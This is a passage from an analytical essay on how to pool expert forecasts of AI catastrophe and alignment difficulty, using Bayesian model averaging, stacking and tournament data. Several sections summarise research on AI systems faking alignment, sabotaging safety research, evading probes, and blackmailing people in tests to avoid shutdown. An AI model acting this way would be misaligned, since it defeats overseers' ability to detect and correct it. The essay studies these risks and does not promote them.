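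Whether a catastrophe happens will also provide little evidence about which rule in that study was better. The logarithmic pool gave a 1.7% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the linear pool gave 10.1%, so the absence of a catastrophe is only 1.09 times as likely under the logarithmic pool. About 34 independent questions like this, all without a catastrophe, would be needed to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher forecast, but that evidence would come too late to benefit anyone.

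Most tests also use questions that resolve quickly. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes a series of US government-sponsored tournaments with horizons from a few weeks to several months. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy arrives slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome.

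A few tests cover decades. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that researchers could not fully score until 2022. To give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, the researchers chose national borders and countries' nuclear status, which change slowly and for reasons experts partly understand. Alignment is harder to forecast because AI changes quickly and nobody has yet aligned a system much more capable than people.

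Even over a large number of questions, forecasts can be accurate on average but poor on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

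### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

Past outcomes may still show whose judgment to trust, even if they can't settle which rule to use. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. Those 38 covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

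The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

On AI progress, the two groups were not equally accurate. The table shows the average probability that each gave to what actually happened.

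| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

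Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. For climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

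The superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate about AI. The two groups tied overall partly because of which subjects the tournament covered.

The tournament gives firmer support for combining forecasts than for trusting any one group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But individuals failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. Both were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly.

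The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about existential risk. It divided them into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result means that neither the worried nor the unworried participants can claim extra weight based on their short-run record. It doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and imprecise measurement makes a real correlation look weaker.

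### Who expected recent AI progress?

The tournament's forecasts date from 2022, before ChatGPT. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of results. It found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months.

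The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

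Todd attributes some of his errors to misjudging trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held. He also underestimated gains in low benchmark scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%, when it is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Thinking in log-odds makes that mistake less likely.

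Other forecasters did well over part of the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks in its survey. The main exception was Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Even for a single benchmark, forecasts depended heavily on who made them. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the survey's forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast was 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

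Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. They commonly misjudged what AI systems could do and how much money those systems would earn.

Todd's ranking may not measure judgment in general, because it covers one short period of fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will do well. The experts who were more accurate on AI benchmarks in the tournament also predicted fast progress on hydrogen, where it made them less accurate. Company leaders also benefit when investors expect rapid progress, so they might have made similar predictions even with weaker evidence.

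### Does accuracy about capabilities count for alignment?

Someone who foresaw how quickly AI would improve may understand the technology better than someone who did not. There is also more reason to trust their estimate of when very capable AI will arrive, and therefore of how long researchers have to develop alignment methods.

But timing is only part of the dispute. The two hypothetical forecasters from earlier agree about alignment but put the chance of catastrophe at 36% and 1.5%. The second gave very capable AI only a 30% chance of arriving this century. If recent progress raises that to the first forecaster's 90%, the second forecaster's total rises to 4.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from a factor of 24 to a factor of 8 without either changing their estimate for alignment. The remaining gap comes from how harmful each thinks a failure of alignment would be, and benchmark scores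 provide little evidence about that.

Fast progress could also make alignment look harder, because it leaves less time for research, or easier, because it provides more capable AI systems to help with that research. If experts earned weight on alignment just by being accurate about capabilities, Todd's ranking would give the most weight to company leaders, who have a financial interest in alignment looking manageable.

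Predictions about alignment itself would be more relevant evidence, but none of the tournament's resolved questions were about alignment. Before running a safety test, for example, researchers could ask members of both camps how often a new model will deceive its users, or whether a training method will permanently remove a known fault. Until researchers have scored a good number of such predictions, it makes sense to let a record on capabilities affect estimates of timing a great deal and estimates of alignment difficulty only a little.

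### Weights from test questions

Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting experts by their performance. The analyst asks each expert test questions from the expert's own field, about quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives the values that they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer fall below their low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored. The table applies this score to three invented experts.

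| Expert | Below the low value | Low value to median | Median to high value | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Second | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Third | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

The third expert gave 90% ranges, but 12 of the 20 answers fell outside them. A separate information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and the analyst can set the weight to zero if the calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff, such as 0.05. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of a million, while information scores usually differ by much less, so in practice the method removes badly overconfident experts and then gives more weight to the more precise of those who remain.

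Critics argue that lasting differences in skill are too hard to measure with a short test. The football contest partly supports them. Chen and colleagues weighted participants by their accumulated scores and found no significant improvement over equal weights. Restricting the linear pool to the best performers did not help either. But they tried only one way of calculating weights. They added a constant to everyone's score to avoid negative weights, which probably left good and mediocre participants with similar influence.

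Selection mattered far more in FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments that compare AI forecasting bots with skilled human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) scored teams of bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won. The ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, too close to zero to distinguish their performance from the humans'. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

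The bot team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, so the full crowd of 2026 bots was about as far behind the humans as that earlier team had been, although the questions were different. Teams of 30 or more bots also did worse than the ten best.

Including everyone hurt the bots' combined forecast but not the football fans', probably because the bots differ more in quality. Many of the bots may also run on the same few language models. Errors cancel when forecasters make different mistakes, but if many weak bots make the same mistake, adding more of them moves the average toward it.

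Selecting alignment experts in the same way would require a comparable record. The previous round, in spring 2026, had 297 scored questions about events within a few months, according to Metaculus. Choosing the team on one set of questions and grading it on another also helps, because some leaders in any contest are lucky.

AI forecasters can build track records quickly, but only on questions that resolve. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. Forecasting elections well does not justify giving a bot more weight than a superforecaster on questions about alignment.

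### One weight per person or one per camp?

When experts have no useful track record, most analysts weight them equally. If the panel is divided, the result then depends on whom the organisers invited. In Example A, recruiting different numbers of optimists and pessimists could change the result even if everyone kept the same opinion.

| Panel | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
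| Three optimists for each pessimist | 68% | 66% | 90% |
| Equal numbers | 46% | 30% | Anywhere from 2% to 90% |
| One optimist for each three pessimists | 24% | 9% | 2% |

Recruiting three optimists for each pessimist moves the linear pool from 46% to 68% without any new evidence about alignment. The median is even more sensitive, since one extra member can move it from 2% to 90% when the panel is almost evenly split.

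Such imbalances can easily arise by accident. A survey of AI company staff might attract more people who think alignment is manageable, and a survey at a conference on AI risk might attract more who don't. Some studies set the balance deliberately. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together the 22 people in its 2023 study because they disagreed, so the number of people on each side doesn't show which view is more common among experts, let alone which is right.

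Another option is to give each camp equal weight, regardless of its size. This fits the argument for linear pooling when one of several rival accounts is correct, where Tammet and colleagues weight each account's forecast by the probability that the account applies. A camp's size may be evidence for its account, but it is not that probability.

A camp's size should count for more if its members reached their views independently. According to the formula Lichtendahl and colleagues use to limit extremizing, k members whose errors have correlation ρ are about as informative as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent people. The table applies this formula to a panel of 30 optimists and 10 pessimists, assuming the same correlation within each camp and none between them.

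| Correlation within each camp | Optimistic camp's weight | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 46% |

If the errors of experts in the same camp are independent, each expert should get equal weight. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors removes most of the larger camp's advantage, and at 0.5 the camps have almost equal weight. Alignment researchers in the same camp read the same papers and often share colleagues and mentors, so a correlation well above 0.1 is plausible. Equal weight per camp is therefore the better approximation for a panel like this one.

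Weighting by camp has its own weakness, because someone has to decide how to divide the experts into camps. Suppose an analyst splits the optimists in Example A into those who trust scalable oversight and those who trust interpretability. If both groups still say 90%, and each of the three camps gets a third of the weight, the linear pool rises from 46% to 61%. Splitting the pessimists instead would lower it to 31%.

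The analyst should therefore define the camps before seeing the forecasts, and put people in separate camps only if their reasons differ enough that one camp could be right while the other is wrong. Publishing the result for several weights also helps. In Example A, each ten percentage points of weight moved from one camp to the other changes the linear pool by 8.8 points, so readers who disagree with the analyst's weights can work out their own answer.

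## What changes if the camps are treated as competing models?

Publishing results for several weights lets readers pick a weight but gives them no reason to prefer one. If the camps hold rival accounts of how AI training works, evidence can give them one. A camp's weight is then the probability that its account is right, and that weight should rise when the camp predicts events better than its rivals.

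### Weights that move with the evidence

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formulas, which are simple for two camps. Let w₁ and w₂ be the camps' weights before a finding, m₁ and m₂ the probabilities they gave that finding in advance, and p₁ and p₂ their forecasts of success once they know about it.

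New weight of the first camp: w₁′ = w₁m₁ / (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂)

Combined forecast: p = w₁′p₁ + w₂′p₂

The combined forecast is always a linear pool, but its weights change with each finding. Only the ratio of m₁ to m₂ matters, so a camp gains no weight by predicting something its rivals also predicted.

Treating the camps as competing models solves the puzzle about the order of pooling and updating. After the laboratory result in Example A, linear pooling gave 72% when pooling came first and 51% when updating came first. But the result should also have changed the camps' weights. Suppose the result has a 60% probability if success is coming and a 20% probability if it is not. The optimists, who give success a 90% chance, should have expected the result with probability 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%. The pessimists, who give success a 2% chance, should have expected it with probability 0.02 × 60%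 + 0.98 × 20% = 21%.

| | Weight before | Probability given to the result | Weight after | Forecast of success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic camp | 50% | 56% | 73% | 96% |
| Pessimistic camp | 50% | 21% | 27% | 6% |

With the new weights, the pooled estimate is 0.73 × 96% + 0.27 × 6% = 72%, the same as from pooling before updating. If the camps are competing models, the 51% estimate is wrong because it comes from keeping the weights equal after a result that one camp had predicted much better than the other.

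Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, prove the general result that updating a linear pool always produces another linear pool, with each expert's weight changed in proportion to how well that expert predicted the data. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) covers the case in which the experts all gave the observed event the same probability beforehand. The weights then stay the same, and pooling and updating give the same answer in either order.

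Logarithmic pooling avoids this puzzle, which earlier looked like an advantage. But in Evans and Guo's algebra, the factors that measure how well each expert predicted the data cancel out when one updates the pool, so the weights never change. A camp that has been wrong ten times in a row keeps all its influence, even though its record is evidence that could decide between rival accounts.

In Example B, the optimists expect a solution in about 3 years and the pessimists in about 48, so each year without a solution is evidence against the optimists' view.

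| Years passed without a solution | Optimistic camp's weight | Pooled chance of a solution in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 33% | 28% |
| 5 | 19% | 16% |
| 10 | 4% | 7% |

The optimists' own forecast barely falls. At every point in the table, they would still give at least a 75% chance of success within the next five years. The pooled chance falls because their forecast gets less weight. The calculation assumes that everyone can tell whether an adequate method exists, but much of the real dispute is about that.

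### Do well-behaved models favour the optimists?

Many people have become more optimistic about alignment because current models behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that this good behavior is weaker evidence than it seems, because the problems expected to make alignment hard have not yet arisen.

One reason alignment may get harder is that people may have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. So far they can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Another reason is that training may bring out malicious characters. This has happened, but the characters were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad intentions while reasoning, and researchers could provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios. Hubinger expects more capable models to produce characters that hide better.

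His largest worry is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, which developers have barely begun. These tasks reward gathering money and influence, so enough training on them might produce a system that pursues its own goals over long periods. Most such systems would have a motive to pretend to be aligned, since this would protect their goals until release. Once a system is pretending, training that rewards only results no longer corrects its goals.

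If he is right, today's models would look much the same whether alignment is as hard as the steam engine or as hard as Apollo. To extend Example A to this case, suppose half of the pessimistic camp's weight belongs to people who think present methods are already failing, and half to people who expect them to fail only when nobody can check a model's work. A new model then behaves well. The optimists had given this an 80% chance, as had the pessimists who expect later failure, while the other pessimists had given it 10%.

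| | Optimists | Expect failure later | Expect failure already | Pooled chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 25% | 25% | 46% |
| After one such finding | 64% | 32% | 4% | 58% |
| After very many | 67% | 33% | 0% | 61% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, each group's forecast of success stays at 90% or 2%. The first good result matters a good deal, but further good results cannot raise the pooled forecast above 61%, however many there are, because they cannot resolve the disagreement that remains.

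Garriga-Alonso replied in a comment on Hubinger's essay. He thinks the field can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. Each aligned model can also help align a slightly more capable successor. And he argues that the older pessimistic picture made predictions that turned out false. Under that picture, AI would pass through the human range of intelligence almost at once and pursue its goals ruthlessly. Instead, progress has been gradual and the models seem rather human. In terms of the formula, he is claiming that the pessimists gave a low probability to what has happened.

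Hubinger agreed that a sudden takeover by one model is unlikely. He worries instead that a misaligned model will sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself. He also thinks that the gap between one model and the next is growing, which would make each handover harder. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that capabilities have risen in a roughly straight line on scales that work like chess ratings, so the gap has stayed about the same. Whether the gap is growing depends on how capability is measured, and nobody knows which measure tracks the difficulty of supervision.

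They also disagreed about a study in which non-experts helped by an AI model did better than either the non-experts or the model alone. Garriga-Alonso took it as evidence that people can supervise stronger systems. A commenter who had worked on a follow-up thought it probably succeeded because the people and the model knew different things, an advantage that would disappear once a model was better at everything. On this reading, pessimists could have predicted the result too, so it should hardly move the weights.

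AI could cause a catastrophe even if alignment is easy. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which steam pumps had never needed, and it reportedly ran into a wall. Later builders could add brakes, but people might not get a second attempt after a failure with very capable AI. This possibility raises the chance of catastrophe if alignment is easy, but it isn't evidence that alignment is hard, so it shouldn't change the camps' weights.

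### Two findings from 2026

In January 2026, Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's models had become much better aligned over six months of 2025. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI tries to draw bad behaviour out of a model and another judges the result. The versions of Claude released in September and November scored better than those released in May. The rate at which models blackmailed people in tests to avoid being shut down fell to almost zero and stayed there. Models from OpenAI and Google improved over the same period.

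Some informed people did not expect this. Early in 2025, Leike was worried enough about deceptive models to write an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well". In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) described a general trend of more capable models being better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

How much this should change the weights depends on the probability the pessimists would have given the improvement beforehand. The table shows the results if the optimists gave it an 80% chance and each camp's own forecast again stays unchanged.

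| Probability the pessimists gave it | Optimistic camp's new weight | Pooled chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 46% |
| 60% | 57% | 52% |
| 40% | 67% | 61% |
| 20% | 80% | 72% |

Pessimists who think like Hubinger belong near the top of the table, since he expects developers to train away faults they can easily detect. Anyone who expected more reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make models steadily more deceptive belongs near the bottom. I would put most published pessimists in the upper half, because their arguments are mainly about AI that surpasses people.

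By contrast, OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra for deceptiveness fits the pessimists' expectations, but an optimist can answer that the tests worked. Garriga-Alonso had predicted in his comment that misaligned characters would misbehave in ways that people can verify. If the optimists had given such an event a 30% chance and the pessimists 60%, then starting again from equal weights, the optimists' weight would drop to 33% and the pooled estimate to 31%.

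With these invented numbers, one finding can raise the pooled estimate to 72% and another can lower it to 31%. Analysts who choose which findings to count after seeing them can therefore push the estimate toward the answer they prefer. They should list the findings that will count before any results are in.

### Predictions that nobody wrote down

The camps have seldom stated probabilities in advance, so people argue afterwards about what each camp predicted. For example, *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, a January 2026 essay, argues that MIRI researchers doubted AI could transform the economy without also having dangerous abilities, and that language models are substantial evidence against that view. A commenter replied that MIRI had been listing everything that might go wrong, as a security engineer would. Most items on a good list of that kind never happen, so their absence is no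 surprise.

Both readings are possible because a list of dangers becomes a forecast only when someone attaches probabilities to it. Suppose a researcher lists 20 independent dangers and two of them occur. The probability of exactly two occurring is 29% if the researcher meant that each had a 10% chance, but only 3% if the researcher meant 30%, so the weights would differ by a factor of ten. Someone who defends the list by saying they did not predict the dangers also can't claim much credit for those that did occur.

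Vague accounts cause a related problem. Yao and colleagues describe a model with an unknown quantity that is probably between −1 and 1. Widening the range of values the modeller allows for from about 10 to about 100 hardly changes the model's fit, but it cuts the model's posterior probability roughly tenfold because the wider range puts probability on values that never appear. A camp that says almost anything could happen will similarly lose to one that made a sharp and correct prediction. When an analyst has to supply a camp's probabilities, a small choice about how widely to spread them can affect the result more than the evidence does.

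Garriga-Alonso has at least named some predictions that could count against him. He expects each new model to take less effort to align than the last, in cases that people can check. He also expects that if a model that seems aligned produces false safety research, it will leave traces in its reasoning or internal activity. His boldest prediction is that developers can train models against probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) without teaching the models to evade them. Hubinger considers such evasion a real risk, so a clear result would shift the weights given to the camps. Nobody can say by how much, because neither of them attached a probability.

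The starting weights are also in dispute. Someone who gives the optimistic account a 10% chance needs five independent findings, each 2.7 times as likely under that account as under the alternative, to raise that chance above 90%. Someone who starts at 50% needs only three. Enough evidence would bring their estimates together, but five audits of similar models by the same company would not be independent of one another.

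### What if every camp is wrong?

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the accounts is true. If none is, with enough data it will usually put nearly all the weight on the least wrong one and forecast as though that account were true.

Suppose the camps make ten similar predictions about new models. The optimists give each a 90% chance of coming true, the pessimists give each 20%, and seven come true. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian averaging gives the optimists almost 99% of the weight, so the pooled forecast for the next prediction is 89%, even though only 70% have come true. If 70 out of 100 came true, the pooled forecast would be even closer to 90%, although by then the optimists would be clearly overconfident.

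Stacking avoids this by choosing weights for the accuracy of the combined forecast. With the logarithmic score, it chooses the weights that maximise

(1/n) × Σ ln(w₁pᵢ₁ + w₂pᵢ₂)

where pᵢ₁ and pᵢ₂ are the probabilities the camps gave to what actually happened in case i. If the analyst fits the models to data, each forecast must come from a version fitted without case i, so that no model gets credit for memorising the answer. In the example, stacking gives the optimists 71% and the pessimists 29%, which makes the pooled forecast 70%.

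Yao and colleagues show the same contrast using data drawn from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and eight candidate curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulate, Bayesian averaging gradually puts all its weight on the curve centred on 3, while stacking keeps a combination of curves and predicts better. When they added copies of the curve centred on 4, each copy increased that curve's total weight under Bayesian averaging but left the stacked forecast unchanged. Stacking would therefore be less sensitive to how an analyst divides the experts into camps.

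*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends stacking for statistical models written by a language model, because there is no reason to expect a true model among them. The same doubt applies to the alignment camps. But stacking needs a record of scored predictions, and Yao and colleagues found it unstable with very small samples. It also fits the weights only to the kinds of cases in that record, so they may fail for AI systems that people can't check, even if they work well for systems that people can.

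A simpler precaution is to reserve some probability for an account nobody has proposed yet, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) represents the catch-all with a set of possible probabilities instead of one number, since nobody knows what an unknown theory would predict. When someone proposes a new theory, its probability comes out of the catch-all's share, and the ratios between the older theories' probabilities stay the same.

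In Example A, suppose each camp gets a weight of 40% and the catch-all gets 20%. The camps contribute 37 percentage points to the chance of success and the catch-all contributes 0 to 20, so the total is between 37% and 57%. If someone then proposes a third account that deserves a 10% weight, taken from the catch-all, and implies a 50% chance of success, the range narrows to 42–52%.

The catch-all's weight can also grow. If something happens that both camps had given only a 5% chance, and the unknown account might have given it as much as 50%, the catch-all's weight could rise from 20% to 71%. An event that surprises both camps is a sign that both are missing something. But the method has a technical weakness. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that the rules in Wenmackers and Romeijn lose the usual guarantee that forecasts will approach those of the true theory as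 evidence accumulates. It offers a version that restores a form of that guarantee.

### Averaging within camps and between them

Sevilla had recommended averaging log-odds by default, but he later drew a flowchart of exceptions. If some forecasters are poorly calibrated outliers, he advises excluding them or using the median. If past combined forecasts were underconfident, he suggests considering extremizing. If the forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, he advises averaging the probabilities, weighting each forecast by the probability that its assumption is true. His example is two AI timelines, one assuming systems like today's and the other assuming that researchers will copy a human brain.

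This suggests the same two steps as for timelines, averaging within each camp (here the log-odds) and then averaging the camps' probabilities. Suppose three optimists say 80%, 90% and 95%, and three pessimists say 0.5%, 2% and 8%.

| Method | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Log-odds within camps, probabilities between them | 46% |
| Probabilities throughout | 46% |
| Log-odds throughout | 30% |

The choice within camps makes almost no difference here, because their members nearly agree. The choice between camps accounts for the whole gap.

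A reader objected that assumptions can be more or less exclusive, and that a person's overall judgment is itself a kind of model. Sevilla speculated in reply that averaging probabilities suits models that divide reality into separate cases, while averaging log-odds suits forecasters who each blend information from many sources. Someone like Hubinger, who takes several accounts seriously, is hard to place in either group. It would help to ask such experts how likely they think each account is, and how likely success would be if it were true. The analyst could then average the log-odds of forecasts that share an account, and combine the results using the accounts' probabilities as weights.

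### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, shows how much this choice can matter. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. The essay adapted these steps from a model that Carlsmith published in 2021. It assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence, which Carlsmith had treated as a separate step, and it added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause by deliberately giving an AI a harmful task.

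| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets conditions that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
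| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The experts were more worried, mainly because they were less confident that people could contain a misaligned system. The two figures for the difficulty of alignment itself differ by less than three points.

The essay then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for estimating the number of alien civilisations. For each step it drew one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers to get the risk in one imaginary world. Of the 5,000 worlds generated this way, slightly more than half had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. The geometric mean of the odds was equivalent to a risk of 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% in the table.

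Critics replied that 1.6% is the wrong summary if each simulated world is one we might be living in. If a fair coin decides whether a risk is 1% or 49%, the risk is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. The critics put the ordinary average of the simulated risks at 9.65%.

A smaller example shows where the low figure comes from. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and half of the respondents give each step 10% while the other half give it 90%. Drawing one estimate at random for each step produces four equally likely worlds, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, as the essay would stress. But the average across all four is 25%, the same as the product of the two steps' average probabilities of 50%. Uncertainty about independent steps creates many low-risk worlds without lowering the average risk. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives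 a risk of 13%.

Multiplying the steps gave 18.7% instead of 9.65% because, as one reader noticed, the averages for the steps were themselves geometric means of odds, which are higher than ordinary averages when many answers are close to 100%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of averages. If the simulated worlds are rival accounts, 9.65% is the better summary of this survey. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* defends the geometric mean only lightly and treats the spread of the results as its main finding, which still holds despite this objection.

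Drawing each step separately also mixes estimates from different camps. In the small example, suppose the same people say 10% for both steps and the others say 90% for both. Two of the four worlds then combine beliefs that no respondent holds together. The other two have risks of 1% and 81%, which average 41%. The essay concedes that its method fails when the steps are correlated. Correlation seems likely here, since someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect a misaligned system to be hard to contain.

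The essay also relies on a single model. Its search of online forums found eleven usable sets of estimates, all from Carlsmith or reviews of his work. They therefore all assigned probabilities to much the same chain of steps, where one low probability makes the total low. A single high probability would instead make the total high in a model where any one of several failures could lead to catastrophe.

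## What happened when AI risk sceptics and concerned experts worked together?

Every method so far takes the experts' forecasts as given. Another approach is to bring the two sides together to work out why they disagree, and see whether the gap narrows, before averaging their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice for AI risk, with a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023. The two sides' forecasts moved little either time, but the second project revealed a good deal about the sources of their disagreement.

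### Where the method comes from

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would change their minds. In science, researchers with conflicting theories usually design a study together, often with a neutral arbiter. They settle the method before they see the results, so neither side can easily dismiss the outcome.

Adversarial collaboration developed in psychology and related fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) lists 17 published examples. One addressed a dispute between the psychologists Miriam Erez and Gary Latham about whether people should take part in setting their own goals. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined projects on regret and on loss aversion, and argued in 2003 that such work would bring science closer to its ideal of building steadily on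 earlier work.

Isch and colleagues also asked 87 participants what they thought of the experience and heard back from 29, who had worked on 13 projects. About 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group said each theory had turned out to hold under different conditions. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, and five people complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, and most rated the research above their other work.

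These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. They also come from disputes that an experiment could address. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes a recurring problem in consciousness research, where theories differ widely in what they try to explain. A good test needs a prediction from every theory, and looking for such a test can lead researchers to experiments on side issues. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe, since nobody can run the experiment and the outcome may not be known until 2100.

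### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other. The 169 participants discussed their forecasts for four months, and the organisers rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, neither group materially changed the other's views. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's early questions.

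The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI.

Besides persuasion, the tournament team wanted to put both groups' probabilities on record, while accepting that both might be wrong. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate policy on these risks rarely state the probabilities they start from.

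Participants also predicted each other's forecasts, which gives a rough measure of how well they understood other people's views. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the best and worst fifths of each group on this measure. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the risk of extinction from all causes at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

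One interpretation is that people who understand both sides end up less worried. A simpler explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so someone with a low estimate who assumed this could predict the others well without understanding their arguments, while someone at 32% would be far off.

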